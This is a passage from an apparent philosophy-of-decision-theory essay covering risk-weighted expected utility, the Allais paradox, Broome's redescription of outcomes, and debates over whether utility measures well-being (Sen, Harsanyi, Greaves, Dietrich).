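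The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is the least it can get. It then adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least the better outcome. The risk function r is non-decreasing, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r is strictly convex, as with r(p) = p², the agent puts extra weight on the worse outcomes, and Buchak calls it risk-avoidant.

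With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the four options have these values:

- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

The agent therefore chooses A and D. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose B and D.

In both choices, the agent can have either an extra 1% chance of winning at least $1 million or a 10% chance of moving up from $1 million to $5 million. The chance of moving up is worth 0.10² × 1 = 0.01 in both. The extra 1% is worth 0.0199 when it raises the chance of winning from 99% to 100%, but only 0.0021 when it raises it from 10% to 11%.

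We can also read this risk function as a penalty for dispersion. If an option has a probability p of reaching some level of utility, then p² is the probability that two independent draws would both reach it. An agent with r(p) = p² therefore values an option at the expected utility of the worse of two draws, which equals the average utility minus half the average gap between the draws. Going from A to B and going from C to D each raise average utility by 0.09. The deduction for the gap rises by 0.0999 from A to B but by only 0.0821 from C to D, so the agent accepts only the second trade. This rule is an exact version of Allais's idea that both the average utility and its spread matter, and it respects dominance.

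It also brings the agent closer to an egalitarian than any expected-utility maximiser can be. With three equally likely futures, r(p) = p² gives the worst a weight of 5/9, the middle one 3/9 and the best 1/9. The judge in the previous section who measures inequality with the Gini index uses the same weights. Buchak has also applied her theory to choices behind a veil of ignorance. Suppose that utility equals goodness and that one outcome of an even gamble is worth 1. Raising that outcome to 2 adds 0.75 to the gamble's value for the agent if the other outcome is worth 9, but only 0.25 if the other is also worth 1, because the improvement then creates a gap. An expected-utility maximiser would value the improvement equally in both cases.

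As Mogensen stresses, being risk-avoidant is distinct from having a concave utility function. An agent whose utility equals the number of dollars it has, and whose risk function is r(p) = p², values the toss for $100 or nothing at 0.5² × 100 = $25. The square-root agent in the first section also valued the toss at $25 when it owned nothing else. With $1,000 in savings, however, the square-root agent preferred the toss to a sure $40, while the risk-avoidant agent would still swap the toss for anything above $25.

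### Whether a rational agent can care about the whole spread

Buchak argues that these preferences can be rational because decision theory is about choosing means to one's ends. An agent's utilities reflect how much it values each outcome, and its probabilities reflect how likely an option is to bring each outcome about. Neither determines how far a chance of doing very well makes up for a chance of doing badly. Expected utility theory requires each chance to count in proportion to its size, but someone who will live through only one of the possible outcomes may reasonably care more about how bad things could get. Mogensen reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonableness. With r(p) = p², the ratio is three to one.

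Critics reply that such an agent will fail to carry out its own plans. Suppose the draw for A or B takes place in two stages. The agent first learns whether its ticket is one of the first 89, in which case it gets $1 million. If not, it chooses between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, the agent with r(p) = p² plans to take the $1 million, since that plan amounts to A, which has a value of 1, while B has a value of 0.9901. But if it reaches the second stage and considers only what can still happen, the lottery is worth (10/11)² × 2, about 1.65, and the $1 million is worth 1. It therefore takes the lottery, even though its plan already allowed for everything that has happened.

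If the agent foresees this, it will pay to avoid information. Suppose it can choose either before or after it learns whether its ticket is one of the first 89. Choosing now gets it $1 million for certain, but it knows that if it waits, it will take the lottery and so end up with B. It would therefore pay a small fee to choose now rather than receive the information for free, as long as the fee left it with a utility above 0.9901. Free information never lowers the prospects of an expected-utility maximiser, because the choice that looks best after each possible answer is the one it would have planned in advance.

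Defenders of expected utility have used arguments like these to derive independence from principles about choices over time. According to Mongin, the economist Mark Machina replied in 1989 that not all of these principles are sound. He rejected the assumption that the agent should disregard outcomes that can no longer occur. If the agent still takes the first 89 tickets into account at the second stage, it values the $1 million at 1 and the lottery at 0.9901, as it did before the draw. It therefore keeps to its plan and has no reason to avoid the information.

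The drawback is that the agent's choice now depends on prizes it can no longer win. If the first 89 tickets would have paid nothing, the agent takes the lottery, and if they would have paid $1 million, it takes the certain $1 million, although its position is otherwise the same. Many people find this hard to accept, but someone who thinks that the value of an outcome depends on what else could have happened already thinks such prizes are relevant. The argument about plans shows what an agent must accept if it rejects independence, but it can't prove that rejecting independence is irrational unless we grant that only the remaining possibilities matter.

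Some philosophers keep expected utility but describe the outcomes more fully, so that getting nothing after turning down a sure million counts as worse than simply getting nothing. Broome has defended this approach. In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley question whether rationality requires Chance Neutrality, their name for the thesis that once something has turned out to be true, how likely it was should make no practical difference. Mogensen notes that if people may rationally care about the chances themselves, choosing A and D can maximise expected utility after all, because the agent's utility function covers chances as well as prizes.

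### Small risks and Rabin's theorem

The paradox involves millions of dollars, but people's choices about small bets also suggest that a curved utility function can't explain all caution. By Rabin's theorem, an expected-utility maximiser that always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000, however large the possible gain.

The repeated discount described in the first section also yields the size of the effect. Let a be the average utility of each of the last $100 that the agent owns. Each of the next $110 is worth on average less than 10/11 of a, and the same discount applies again to every further block of $110. Adding up all these blocks gives

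110a × [10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + …] = 1,100a,

so no gain, however large, can add more than 1,100a. In the other direction, each block of $110 that the agent loses is worth at least 11/10 as much as the one before. Losing $1,000 therefore costs it at least 1,517a.

The result holds even if the agent doesn't refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Nobody does, since a billionaire has little reason to. Suppose the agent would refuse the bet only while its wealth is between $1,000 below and $10,000 above its current level. Every dollar above that range is then worth less than a/5,800, so a gain of $1 million adds less than 1,300a. The agent must still refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1 million.

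A risk-avoidant agent can turn down the small bet without this consequence. If its utility is linear in money and r(p) = p², it values an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −$47.50, so it refuses the bet at every level of wealth. It accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining G dollars whenever G is above 3,000. This is the kind of explanation Allais wanted, because the agent's caution comes from the spread of outcomes rather than from a rapid fall in the value of additional money.

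Small bets are still weak evidence that people care about dispersion. Rabin's own explanation, that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, accounts for the same refusals. And the risk-avoidant agent refuses the small bet only if it considers the bet apart from its other risks. Suppose its wealth next year is equally likely to be any of n amounts, each more than $210 apart, and the bet is independent of which amount it gets. Adding the bet then changes the value of its prospects by 5 − 52.5/n dollars, which is −$47.50 when n is 1 but positive once n reaches 11. An agent with at least that much uncertainty about its future wealth should take the bet, because the bet barely affects the overall spread.

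## Broome's defence of expected utility by redescribing outcomes

The contradiction in Allais's choices depends on treating every $0 in the table as the same outcome. The philosopher John Broome rejected this assumption in two works of 1991, *Rationality and the sure-thing principle* and the book *Weighing Goods*. Someone who turns down a certain million and then draws ticket 100 gets no money and is bitterly disappointed as well. Someone who enters a lottery she will probably lose also gets no money, but she never expected any. If these are two different outcomes, the table should say so:

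| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 and disappointment |
| C | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

The sure-thing principle still requires an agent to ignore tickets 1–89 in both choices. On the other 11 tickets A is the same as C, as before, but B now differs from D, so choosing A and D no longer violates the principle. Write u(d) for the utility of getting nothing and being disappointed. Preferring A to B now means that

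0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(d),

and preferring D to C still means that

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

Both can be true if u(d) is far enough below u(0).

u(d) may have to be far below the utility of getting nothing without disappointment. If nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, then u(d) must be lower than −9, so disappointment must take away more than nine times the utility that the first million adds. The loss must be this large because it occurs on only one ticket, while B gives an extra unit of utility on ten. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.2, u(d) only has to be below −1. Disappointment is therefore a more believable explanation for people to whom the extra four million would mean little.

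Allais's basic objection was that possible futures interact, so nobody can value them one at a time. Broome replied that they interact through feelings, and that each feeling occurs within a particular future. The chooser is disappointed because she could have had a million, but she is disappointed only if ticket 100 comes up. We can therefore count her disappointment as part of that future and still value each future separately.

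This creates a technical problem for Savage's proof, which assumes that the agent has preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to possible futures. One of these would give "$0 and disappointment" on all 100 tickets, but nobody can be disappointed in this way by a draw that could not have gone better. Broome admitted that such an option looks causally impossible and may have no place in anyone's preferences. He didn't think this was serious, because the expected utility formula can be true even if one of the proof's assumptions is false. But it makes u(d) harder to measure, since we can't offer her the disappointment for certain and see what she would swap it for.

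### Maurice and the triviality objection

If a new outcome can remove this conflict, it seems that new outcomes could remove any conflict. Samuelson conceded in 1952 that if he answered every violation of an axiom by adding another dimension to the outcomes, people could fairly call his theory irrefutable and meaningless.

Some redescriptions are clearly legitimate. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells Amartya Sen's example of a friend who offers you one of two pieces of fruit and keeps the other. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Offered the two apples, you politely take the small one. These choices form a cycle, which transitivity forbids, but only if we ignore that it would be rude to take the big apple and leave your friend the small one.

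Broome's own example is a man called Maurice. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. Maurice defends himself by saying that it is cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing, but not when he could be sightseeing. He is therefore dealing with four outcomes, which he ranks as follows:

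1. staying at home instead of going to Rome
2. going to Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home instead of going mountaineering

This list contains no cycle. But anybody with cyclical preferences could make the same move, with or without a story about cowardice. If an outcome always includes the option that the agent turned down, then different choices never share an outcome, so transitivity rules out no pattern of choices. The sure-thing principle would become empty in the same way.

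Broome suggested two ways to prevent this. One is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to distinguish outcomes as finely as we like but add what he called rational requirements of indifference, which require an agent to be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference between them makes a preference rational. Both methods give the same result for Maurice. If it is not rational for him to care which trip he passed up, then the first and last items on his list are the same outcome under the first method, and two outcomes he must rank equally under the second. But he ranks Rome and mountaineering between them, so his preferences are irrational. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason to care, his preferences are rational.

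The axioms can't settle which of these is true. We have to ask whether it makes sense to mind staying at home more when the alternative was a mountain. In Allais's case, it clearly makes sense to distinguish between ways of getting nothing, at least for people who would feel disappointed, because disappointment is unpleasant and it is rational to prefer getting nothing without it. A difference in the colour of the lottery tickets could not reconcile A and D with expected utility. Other writers wanted stricter limits on which differences count. Allais would have distinguished outcomes only by the money they pay, which preserves his paradox, and Sen would have allowed any difference outside the agent's mind, which excludes disappointment. Excluding feelings seems too strict, because much of what people want from an outcome is a feeling.

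Broome's solution creates a problem for anyone who agrees with the philosopher David Hume that reason does not determine what we should want. A moderate Humean lets people prefer anything to anything, provided that their preferences are consistent. But requiring consistency rules out no preferences until we have specified which outcomes count as the same, and on Broome's account that depends on which preferences are rational. He concluded that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean", where an extreme Humean permits any pattern of preferences.

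James Dreier tried to save the moderate position by making the right description of the options depend on the agent's own attitudes. He would ask Maurice whether he prefers staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, or going mountaineering. Nobody can offer Maurice this choice, but if he prefers the first, he really does care about what he turns down, and his cycle is harmless. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She likes skiing more than being at home, and Rome more than skiing, but she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She fails Dreier's test because she prefers skiing to being at home whatever else was on offer, yet her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Dreier could test her on every such comparison, including those about Rome, but Mamou thinks this demands too much of agents.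 Mamou concludes that decision theory takes a description of the options for granted, and that we need a separate theory of which descriptions are right.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that any behaviour can fit expected utility, since we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. His position is consistent, but it means we can't use expected utility theory to decide whether it is rational to dislike spread. Baccelli and Mongin, in *Can redescriptions of outcomes salvage the axioms of decision theory?*, examine three cases of redescription and conclude that there is "no easy way out from the paradoxes of decision theory". Broome's version does still restrict choice, because it permits A and D only to people with a good reason to treat the two zeros differently.

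### An agent that feels no disappointment

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes Bob, who seems to fall into the second group and resembles the coffee drinker with the high tolerance. He would get as much pleasure from a second $50 as from the first, but he prefers $50 for sure to a coin toss for $100 or nothing, and his reason concerns the gamble as a whole.

Suppose that Bob is also perfectly calm about losing. We could distinguish him from someone who fears disappointment by giving both of them a drug that prevents it before they choose between A and B. If the outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, someone who preferred A only because she feared disappointment should now switch to B, which has an expected utility of 1.09 compared with 1 for A. If Bob maximises risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p², he still chooses A, because he values B at 0.9901.

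If Bob has no good reason to distinguish the zero on ticket 100 in B from the zero in D, then on Broome's view he must treat them alike, and choosing A and D is irrational. Savage reached the same verdict, and it would need a further argument to convince anyone who sympathises with Bob. Alternatively, we can allow that it is rational to care about having been exposed to risk. But Bob is exposed to the risk in B whichever ticket he draws, so the $1 million he wins on tickets 1–89 in B also differs from the $1 million in A. A and B then have no outcome in common, so the sure-thing principle doesn't apply to the choice between them.

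Buchak thinks this kind of redescription puts the value in the wrong place. A gamble's minimum payoff and the spread of its possible payoffs are what she calls global properties, which belong to the gamble as a whole and not to any one outcome. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* she presents the problem as a dilemma. If outcomes may include everything about the gamble and we may assign them any utilities we like, we can attribute many different utility functions to the same agent, and any probabilities at all. If we restrict the descriptions or utilities enough to prevent this, she argues, we can't assign utilities consistently.

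The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who defends redescription in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), found a consistent assignment. He takes each level of utility that a gamble might yield, works out how much it contributes to the gamble's risk-weighted expected utility, and divides the contribution by its probability. The result is the new utility of getting that outcome from that gamble. For Bob and option B this gives:

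- $0: 0 × (1 − 0.99²)/0.01 = 0
- $1 million: 1 × (0.99² − 0.10²)/0.89 = 1.09
- $5 million: 2 × 0.10²/0.10 = 0.2

If we multiply these by their probabilities and add them up, we get 0.9901 again, which is how much Bob values B. By using the same method for every gamble, we can describe all of Bob's choices as maximising expected utility. Pettigrew can therefore hold that only expected-utility maximisers are rational without calling Bob irrational.

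Buchak accepts that the method is consistent but denies that the new numbers measure anything. In the list above, winning $5 million from B is worth much less than winning $1 million, although Bob would always rather have the $5 million. She allows that this might be tolerable, since each number describes an outcome together with its place in a gamble. Her more serious objection is that even the order of the numbers is arbitrary. Adding 2 to Bob's original utilities doesn't change his preferences, but his new utilities for the three outcomes of B become 3.98, 3.27 and 0.4, which makes winning nothing the best of the three. If there is any fact about how Bob ranks these outcomes, the method can't be measuring it.

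Pettigrew's numbers summarise Bob's choices correctly but leave out his reason for them, and the comparison with inequality depends on that reason. Bob chooses as he does because he dislikes the spread of B, and none of the three numbers measures how he feels about any of the three results.

### Chances as objects of desire

Stefánsson and Bradley agree that people can care about risk without having feelings about it, but they think expected utility can allow for this explicitly. They describe a mountaineer who doesn't want to die or get hurt, but thinks a climb is worth little unless it carries some risk of both. She enjoys the excitement, but she would value an equally exciting simulated climb much less. They also describe a man whose father is about to give a spare watch to the man's sibling. He doesn't want the watch, but is outraged until his father agrees to toss a coin for it.

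Broome could handle both cases by redescribing the outcomes, calling climbs "worthwhile" or "worthless" and the result of the father's decision "fair" or "unfair". Stefánsson and Bradley reply that these words only hide the chances inside the outcomes, since a climb is worthwhile to the climber because it is risky. They would rather include the chances explicitly, so that a complete outcome specifies what happened and how likely it was. They regard this as a principled use of Broome's strategy.

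Their argument shows what ordinary expected utility theory assumes about chances. Let V be how desirable something is to the agent. The value of a lottery is then

V(lottery) = sum of [credence in the prize, given the lottery] × V(prize and the lottery's chances),

with one term for each prize. The agent's credence in a prize is how strongly she expects to win it, and a rational agent who knows the chance of winning will set her credence equal to it. If she also satisfies Chance Neutrality, so that she doesn't care how likely a prize was once she has it, then V(prize and the lottery's chances) is just V(prize). The value of the lottery becomes the average value of its prizes, weighted by their chances, which is the von Neumann–Morgenstern formula. Anyone who accepts the rule about credences but doesn't think rationality demands this formula has to give up Chance Neutrality as a requirement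 of rationality.

Stefánsson and Bradley reject the formula as a requirement mainly because of Rabin's theorem about small bets. Small bets are as weak a reason here as they were for Allais. The mountaineer is better evidence against the requirement, because she would value her climb less if she learned afterwards that it had been safe all along.

An agent like this still maximises an expectation. Suppose that Bob values $1 million at 1 and $5 million at 2, and that being certain of winning is worth another 0.1 to him. He then prefers A (1.1) to B (1.09) and D (0.20) to C (0.11). This accounts for the same two choices as Buchak's risk function, but it treats Bob's caution as one more desire, whereas Buchak treats it as an attitude separate from desire and belief. Stefánsson and Bradley acknowledge that the two approaches may predict much the same behaviour.

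Stefánsson and Bradley's proposal also gives a definite answer to Broome's question about which outcomes are different. A certain million and a million that depended on luck are different outcomes if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Many people will doubt that this preference is rational if the luck left no trace. Stefánsson and Bradley mention a driver who gets home safely and finds that a wheel was about to come off. On the orthodox view, nothing bad has happened to her. If we think her journey went worse than one with a sound wheel, even if she had never found out about the wheel, then we can also count Bob as rational.

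Bradley (2014), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, connects the value of chances to fairness by suggesting that chances, like money, can have diminishing marginal value. He suggests that this explains why a lottery seems the best way to allocate a good that people can't share. Suppose a father has one watch to give to one of his two children, and a chance p of getting it is worth √p to each child. Giving it to one of them outright has a total value of 1, while tossing a coin has a total value of √½ + √½, or about 1.41. A father who tosses the coin is averse to inequality in his children's chances.

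But to explain Allais's choices, the value of chances must follow the opposite pattern. Let v(p) be the value of a chance p of $1 million, and suppose that an option is worth the sum of the values of the chances it offers. Someone who prefers A to B must value a 10% chance of $5 million at less than v(1) − v(0.89). If she also prefers D to C, she must value it at more than v(0.11). So the last 11 percentage points of her chance of $1 million are worth more to her than the first 11, whereas on Bradley's hypothesis the first 11 are worth more. A person can consistently value her own chances in one way and the distribution of chances among her children in another. But a taste for certainty and a taste for equal chances are then different attitudes, even though both make chances valuable in themselves.

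### Unfairness inside each person's situation

Broome also extended his strategy beyond feelings, in discussing a case of Diamond's with the same structure as the watch example. In Diamond's case, one person gets a good outright although a lottery would have given two people an equal chance of it. The result is unfair even if nobody feels aggrieved, and it is unfair only because of what could have happened instead. Broome replied that unfairness can still be a property of the outcome, since some properties depend on what might have been. For example, a ship that rots on the seabed without ever catching fire was still flammable. This reply let him keep the sure-thing principle, though he later gave up this treatment of fairness.

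Redescribing outcomes also helps with a problem about planning. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, point out that arguments about consistent choice over time apply to preferences for fairness as well as to aversion to risk. Suppose the father tosses the coin and the sibling wins. He still has one watch and two children. If tossing a coin was better than giving the watch away without one, he seems to have the same reason to toss it again. If the outcome is described as "the sibling gets the watch after a fair toss", that reason disappears and he can hand over the watch.

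An egalitarian can redescribe distributions of goodness in the same way. Someone who objects to gaps between people violates independence across people if each person's situation consists only of how much goodness she has. Suppose instead that having less than someone else is unfair, and that this unfairness makes a person's own situation worse by a quarter of the gap. If two people have 9 and 1, their situations are worth 9 and −1, for a total of 8, while two people with 5 each have a total of 10. The egalitarian now prefers the equal distribution just by adding up what each person's situation is worth.

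She also has an answer to the levelling-down objection. If the first person's 9 falls to 1, the other person's −1 rises to 1, so the change is good for somebody, even though the total falls from 8 to 2. Whether we believe this depends on whether being worse off than others is bad for a person who never notices it, which is the question Bob raised about risk.

Under Broome's test, the egalitarian has to say why it is rational to prefer having 1 when others have 1 to having 1 when others have 9, and unfairness is a plausible answer. An expected-utility maximiser who dislikes spread has to say why having 1 is worse when she might have had 9. She can point to her disappointment if she would feel any. Otherwise, she has to claim that the lost chance itself makes her situation worse, or else treat having 1 the same whether or not she might have had 9.

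## Whether utility measures how good an outcome is

The miser in the first section satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory, yet he accepts less expected goodness to have goodness spread more evenly across his possible futures. Some philosophers and economists doubt that this description makes sense, because they accept a claim that Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli, who assumed it in 1738.

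### Bernoulli's hypothesis

According to the hypothesis, one prospect is better for a person than another if and only if its expected goodness is higher. For outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, expected goodness is

p₁g(x₁) + p₂g(x₂) + … + pₙg(xₙ).

An even chance of 9 or 1 units of goodness must then be exactly as good for her as 5 units for sure. Dietrich (2026) calls this requirement intrinsic risk neutrality in *Welfare vs. Utility* and shows that, under mild technical conditions, it is equivalent to the full hypothesis.

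Bernoulli's hypothesis is about what is better for a person, which may differ from what she prefers. In the preface to *Weighing Goods*, Broome explains that he took his methods from utility theory, which economists developed for preferences, and applied them to the structure of good. The miser might be choosing the prospect that is worse for him, in which case Bernoulli's hypothesis could still be true. To set this possibility aside, we assume from here on that every agent prefers whichever prospect is better for it.

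If the hypothesis is true, the expectation of g ranks all prospects in the agent's order of preference. Only the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility u has that property, apart from the choice of zero and unit, so g and u are the same scale. The agent is then never risk-averse about goodness. If its utility is the square root of its money, each extra dollar does it less good than the last, and $25 does it half as much good as $100, measured from having no money. If the hypothesis is false, u may be a concave function of g, and an agent can accept less expected goodness in return for a more even spread of goodness across possible outcomes without violating any axiom.

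The hypothesis is easy to assume by accident. Broome points out in *Lessons from economics* that expected utility theorists define utility as the value of a function that represents a person's preferences "in an expectational way". Anyone who satisfies the axioms therefore maximises expected utility by definition. It doesn't follow that she maximises expected goodness, unless we define amounts of goodness in the same way.

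### Broome's argument from weighing

Broome grants that the hypothesis looks implausible at first, because it requires people to be neutral about risks to their own good. If we could measure amounts of good independently, it would be hard to see why a gamble must be exactly as good as the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes. He thinks we have no such independent measure. We have a fairly firm grasp of which of two things is better, but he doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better. Greaves (2017) quotes the passage expressing this doubt in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.

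In *Weighing Goods*, Broome suggests that amounts of good get their meaning from how we weigh goods against each other. Suppose a doctor offers a patient in moderate pain a treatment with an even chance of ending her pain and an even chance of making it severe, and that having the treatment is exactly as good for her as refusing it. The possible gain then counts for exactly as much as the possible loss. On this view, saying that the difference between moderate pain and none is the same size as the difference between severe pain and moderate means that the two count equally in this way. Utility measures how much each difference counts when we weigh one possible future against another, so it also measures amounts of good.

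Broome can ask what "smaller" means if someone objects that the loss is smaller than the gain and that the patient hesitates only because she dislikes risk to her good. If the only evidence about the sizes of the two differences is how they weigh against each other, the objector has described the same facts in a more complicated way.

This gives Allais part of what he wanted, because a person can be as cautious as she likes about money or the intensity of her pleasures and still be rational. But Broome concludes that when utility determines the amounts of good, we can't also describe her as cautious about good.

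People also weigh goods when no risk is involved, and the argument is weaker if those weighings differ from the ones they make under risk. The patient might think that it takes two years without pain to make up for one year of severe pain. That would suggest the loss is twice the size of the gain, while her view of the treatment suggests they are equal. Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, tries to connect the two kinds of weighing. He argues that if the good in a life is an aggregate of the good at each time, then the utilities used to weigh possible futures against each other also serve to weigh times against each other, which supports treating them as a measure of good. Someone who thinks a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even if both contain equally good years, will reject that premise.

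If Broome is right, the priority view also faces a problem. If the size of a benefit is just how much it counts, a benefit to a badly off person can't count for more than an equal benefit to someone better off. This may be why Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, doubts that the priority view is intelligible. Egalitarians who object to gaps between people don't face quite the same problem, because their value function is not a sum with a separate term for each person.

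### The objection from Sen and Weymark

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known objection to treating utility as a measure of well-being. He was responding to John Harsanyi, who had argued that social good is a sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and took this to prove utilitarianism. Weymark (1991) later developed the objection formally in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*.

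Any increasing function of u ranks sure outcomes in the same order as u. The von Neumann–Morgenstern function is special because its expectation also ranks gambles, but Sen and Weymark see no reason why a measure of well-being must have that property. According to Greaves, u measures goodness only if the ratios between differences in utility match the ratios between differences in goodness, and the representation theorem guarantees only that the two scales put outcomes in the same order.

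The earlier traveller had a utility of 0 for Amsterdam, ¾ for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. Suppose her goodness scale also runs from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff. If her utility equals her goodness, going to Bangkok instead of Amsterdam gives her three-quarters of the benefit of going to Cardiff. A second traveller has the same utilities and makes the same choice about every lottery of holidays, but his utility is the square root of his goodness (u = √g), so Bangkok gives him only 9/16 of the benefit. If he accepts Bangkok instead of a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam, he gives up 3/16 of a unit of expected goodness, while she gives up none by making the same choice.

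Harsanyi never really answered this. Sen had said that nobody is obliged to talk about von Neumann–Morgenstern values whenever they talk about welfare. Harsanyi replied that if we use these utilities to represent people's interests when we choose social policies, refusing to call them welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". He assumed that a policy-maker who adds up people's utilities must be adding up their welfare. But for the second traveller, she would be adding the square root of his welfare.

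Sen's objection became widely accepted, though perhaps not entirely on its merits. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse the objection without examining it further, and those who worked along utilitarian lines made little effort to answer it.

In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepted that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had rightly pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still thought their proposal fell short as a normative argument. The cube of u is less convenient than u for calculating the value of gambles, but we need some further reason to think that it is a worse measure of how well someone's life is going. Broome's claim about meaning is supposed to be that reason, so the dispute depends on whether we had a notion of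 amounts of good before we had decision theory.

### Whether the dispute is about words

Greaves argues that we had such a notion but that it was indeterminate. She first offers two explanations of why Sen and Harsanyi talked past each other. Harsanyi may have been an operationalist, who thinks that a quantity is meaningful only if we can specify how to measure it. Choices between gambles give us a way to measure utility, and he knew of no other way to measure well-being. Sen was willing to treat amounts of well-being as basic and to rely on introspection.

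Greaves rejects both operationalism and the reliance on introspection. Operationalism is too strict because it would rule out concepts like mass, which physicists can't define by a measurement that makes no use of force or other theoretical notions. Relying on introspection is too permissive. Introspection can't give content to the question of whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg", a word that has no other use, even if someone insists that the question must have an answer.

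She compares well-being to the size of cubic packages. Everyone agrees that a cube with two-metre sides is bigger than one with one-metre sides, but it has twice the width, four times the area on each face and eight times the volume. A package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide if the phrase refers to width, but not if it refers to volume, and ordinary talk about size doesn't settle which is meant. Similarly, everyone can agree that Bangkok is better for a traveller than Amsterdam and worse than Cardiff, even if the ordinary meaning of "well-being" doesn't determine whether it is ¾ or 9/16 of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

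In that case Harsanyi was entitled to choose a more precise meaning and ask whether utilitarianism is true on it. Physicists did something similar with mass. Newtonians thought that mass stays the same at every speed and that momentum is mass times velocity. According to special relativity, no single quantity satisfies both claims, so later textbooks defined "mass" as one quantity or the other. On this view Sen had no substantive disagreement with Harsanyi, and Greaves calls the critique "a semantic storm in a teacup".

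A new definition of goodness has to respect whatever the old usage settled, so her argument seems stronger for whole lives than for simple pleasures. The second coffee drinker in the first section enjoys each cup as much as the last, but if we define goodness by his choices between gambles, the second cup does him less good than the first. Anyone who thinks the good he gets from coffee is just his enjoyment of it will call this a mistake rather than a clarification. With careers, it is much less clear that we already know whether medicine is better than law by twice as much as law is better than unemployment.

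Greaves's argument also permits other definitions. If the old notion was indeterminate, someone else may define amounts of good by the intensity of people's experiences, and on that scale an expected-utility maximiser can be risk-averse in goodness. Vindicating Harsanyi therefore doesn't establish Bernoulli's hypothesis in any sense that excludes the miser. Whether an agent is averse to unevenness in its goodness would have no answer until we chose a scale.

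### One utility curve with many explanations

More recent work often assumes that well-being has its own scale and that people can have attitudes to risk on that scale. In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue against the common view that expected utility theory ties risk aversion to the diminishing marginal utility of wealth. On their account, how people feel about risk depends on both the marginal utility of money and a separate attitude to "pure risk". Dietrich likewise treats utility as a mixture of welfare, which corresponds to our g, and an attitude to risk in welfare.

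We can write the mixture as u(m) = v(g(m)), as before. Dietrich derives a formula for how the two parts combine in the Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion, r. With the signs arranged to match the definition in the first section, it is

r = −g″/g′ + g′ × (−v″/v′).

The first term is the rate at which the marginal goodness of money falls. The second is the agent's aversion to risk in goodness, multiplied by the goodness that an extra dollar brings. Five agents who all have u = √m show how much room this leaves. Each of them has a risk aversion of 0.005 at a wealth of $100:

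| Goodness | Utility | Due to falling marginal goodness | Due to aversion to risk in goodness |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = √m | u = g | 0.005 | 0 |
| g = m^(3/4) | u = g^(2/3) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| g = m | u = √g | 0 | 0.005 |
| g = m² | u = g^(1/4) | −0.01 | 0.015 |
| g = m^(1/4) | u = g² | 0.0075 | −0.0025 |

The agent with g = m² gets more good from each dollar than from the one before, but it dislikes risk in goodness so much that it is still cautious about money. The last agent is the risk-seeker from the second section. No choice between monetary gambles can distinguish the five agents.

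As Dietrich describes their position, Buchak and the economist Peter Wakker avoid this problem by taking utility to reflect welfare alone and a person's caution to show up only in how she weights probabilities. That is a natural reading of risk-weighted expected utility. But an agent that satisfies independence doesn't distort probabilities, so on this reading its utility is simply its welfare. This reading therefore rules out the miser only by definition.

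### Dietrich's attempt to recover welfare from choices

Dietrich thinks that choices can reveal welfare if we add some assumptions about it. His main assumption is that the agent has a constant attitude to risk in welfare. Suppose an even chance of 1 or 2 units of welfare is as good for the agent as 1.4 units for sure. Then an even chance of 2 or 3 units must be as good as 2.4 units for sure. Bernoulli's hypothesis is the special case in which the sure amounts are 1.5 and 2.5.

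This already excludes the miser. He finds an even chance of 9 or 1 as good as 4 for sure, but if we raise both outcomes by 10, the sure amount rises to about 14.7 instead of 14. Under Dietrich's assumption, and with suitable units, utility has to take the form

u = (e^(ρg) − 1)/ρ,

where the agent is averse to risk in goodness if ρ is negative, seeks it if ρ is positive and is neutral in the limit where ρ is 0.

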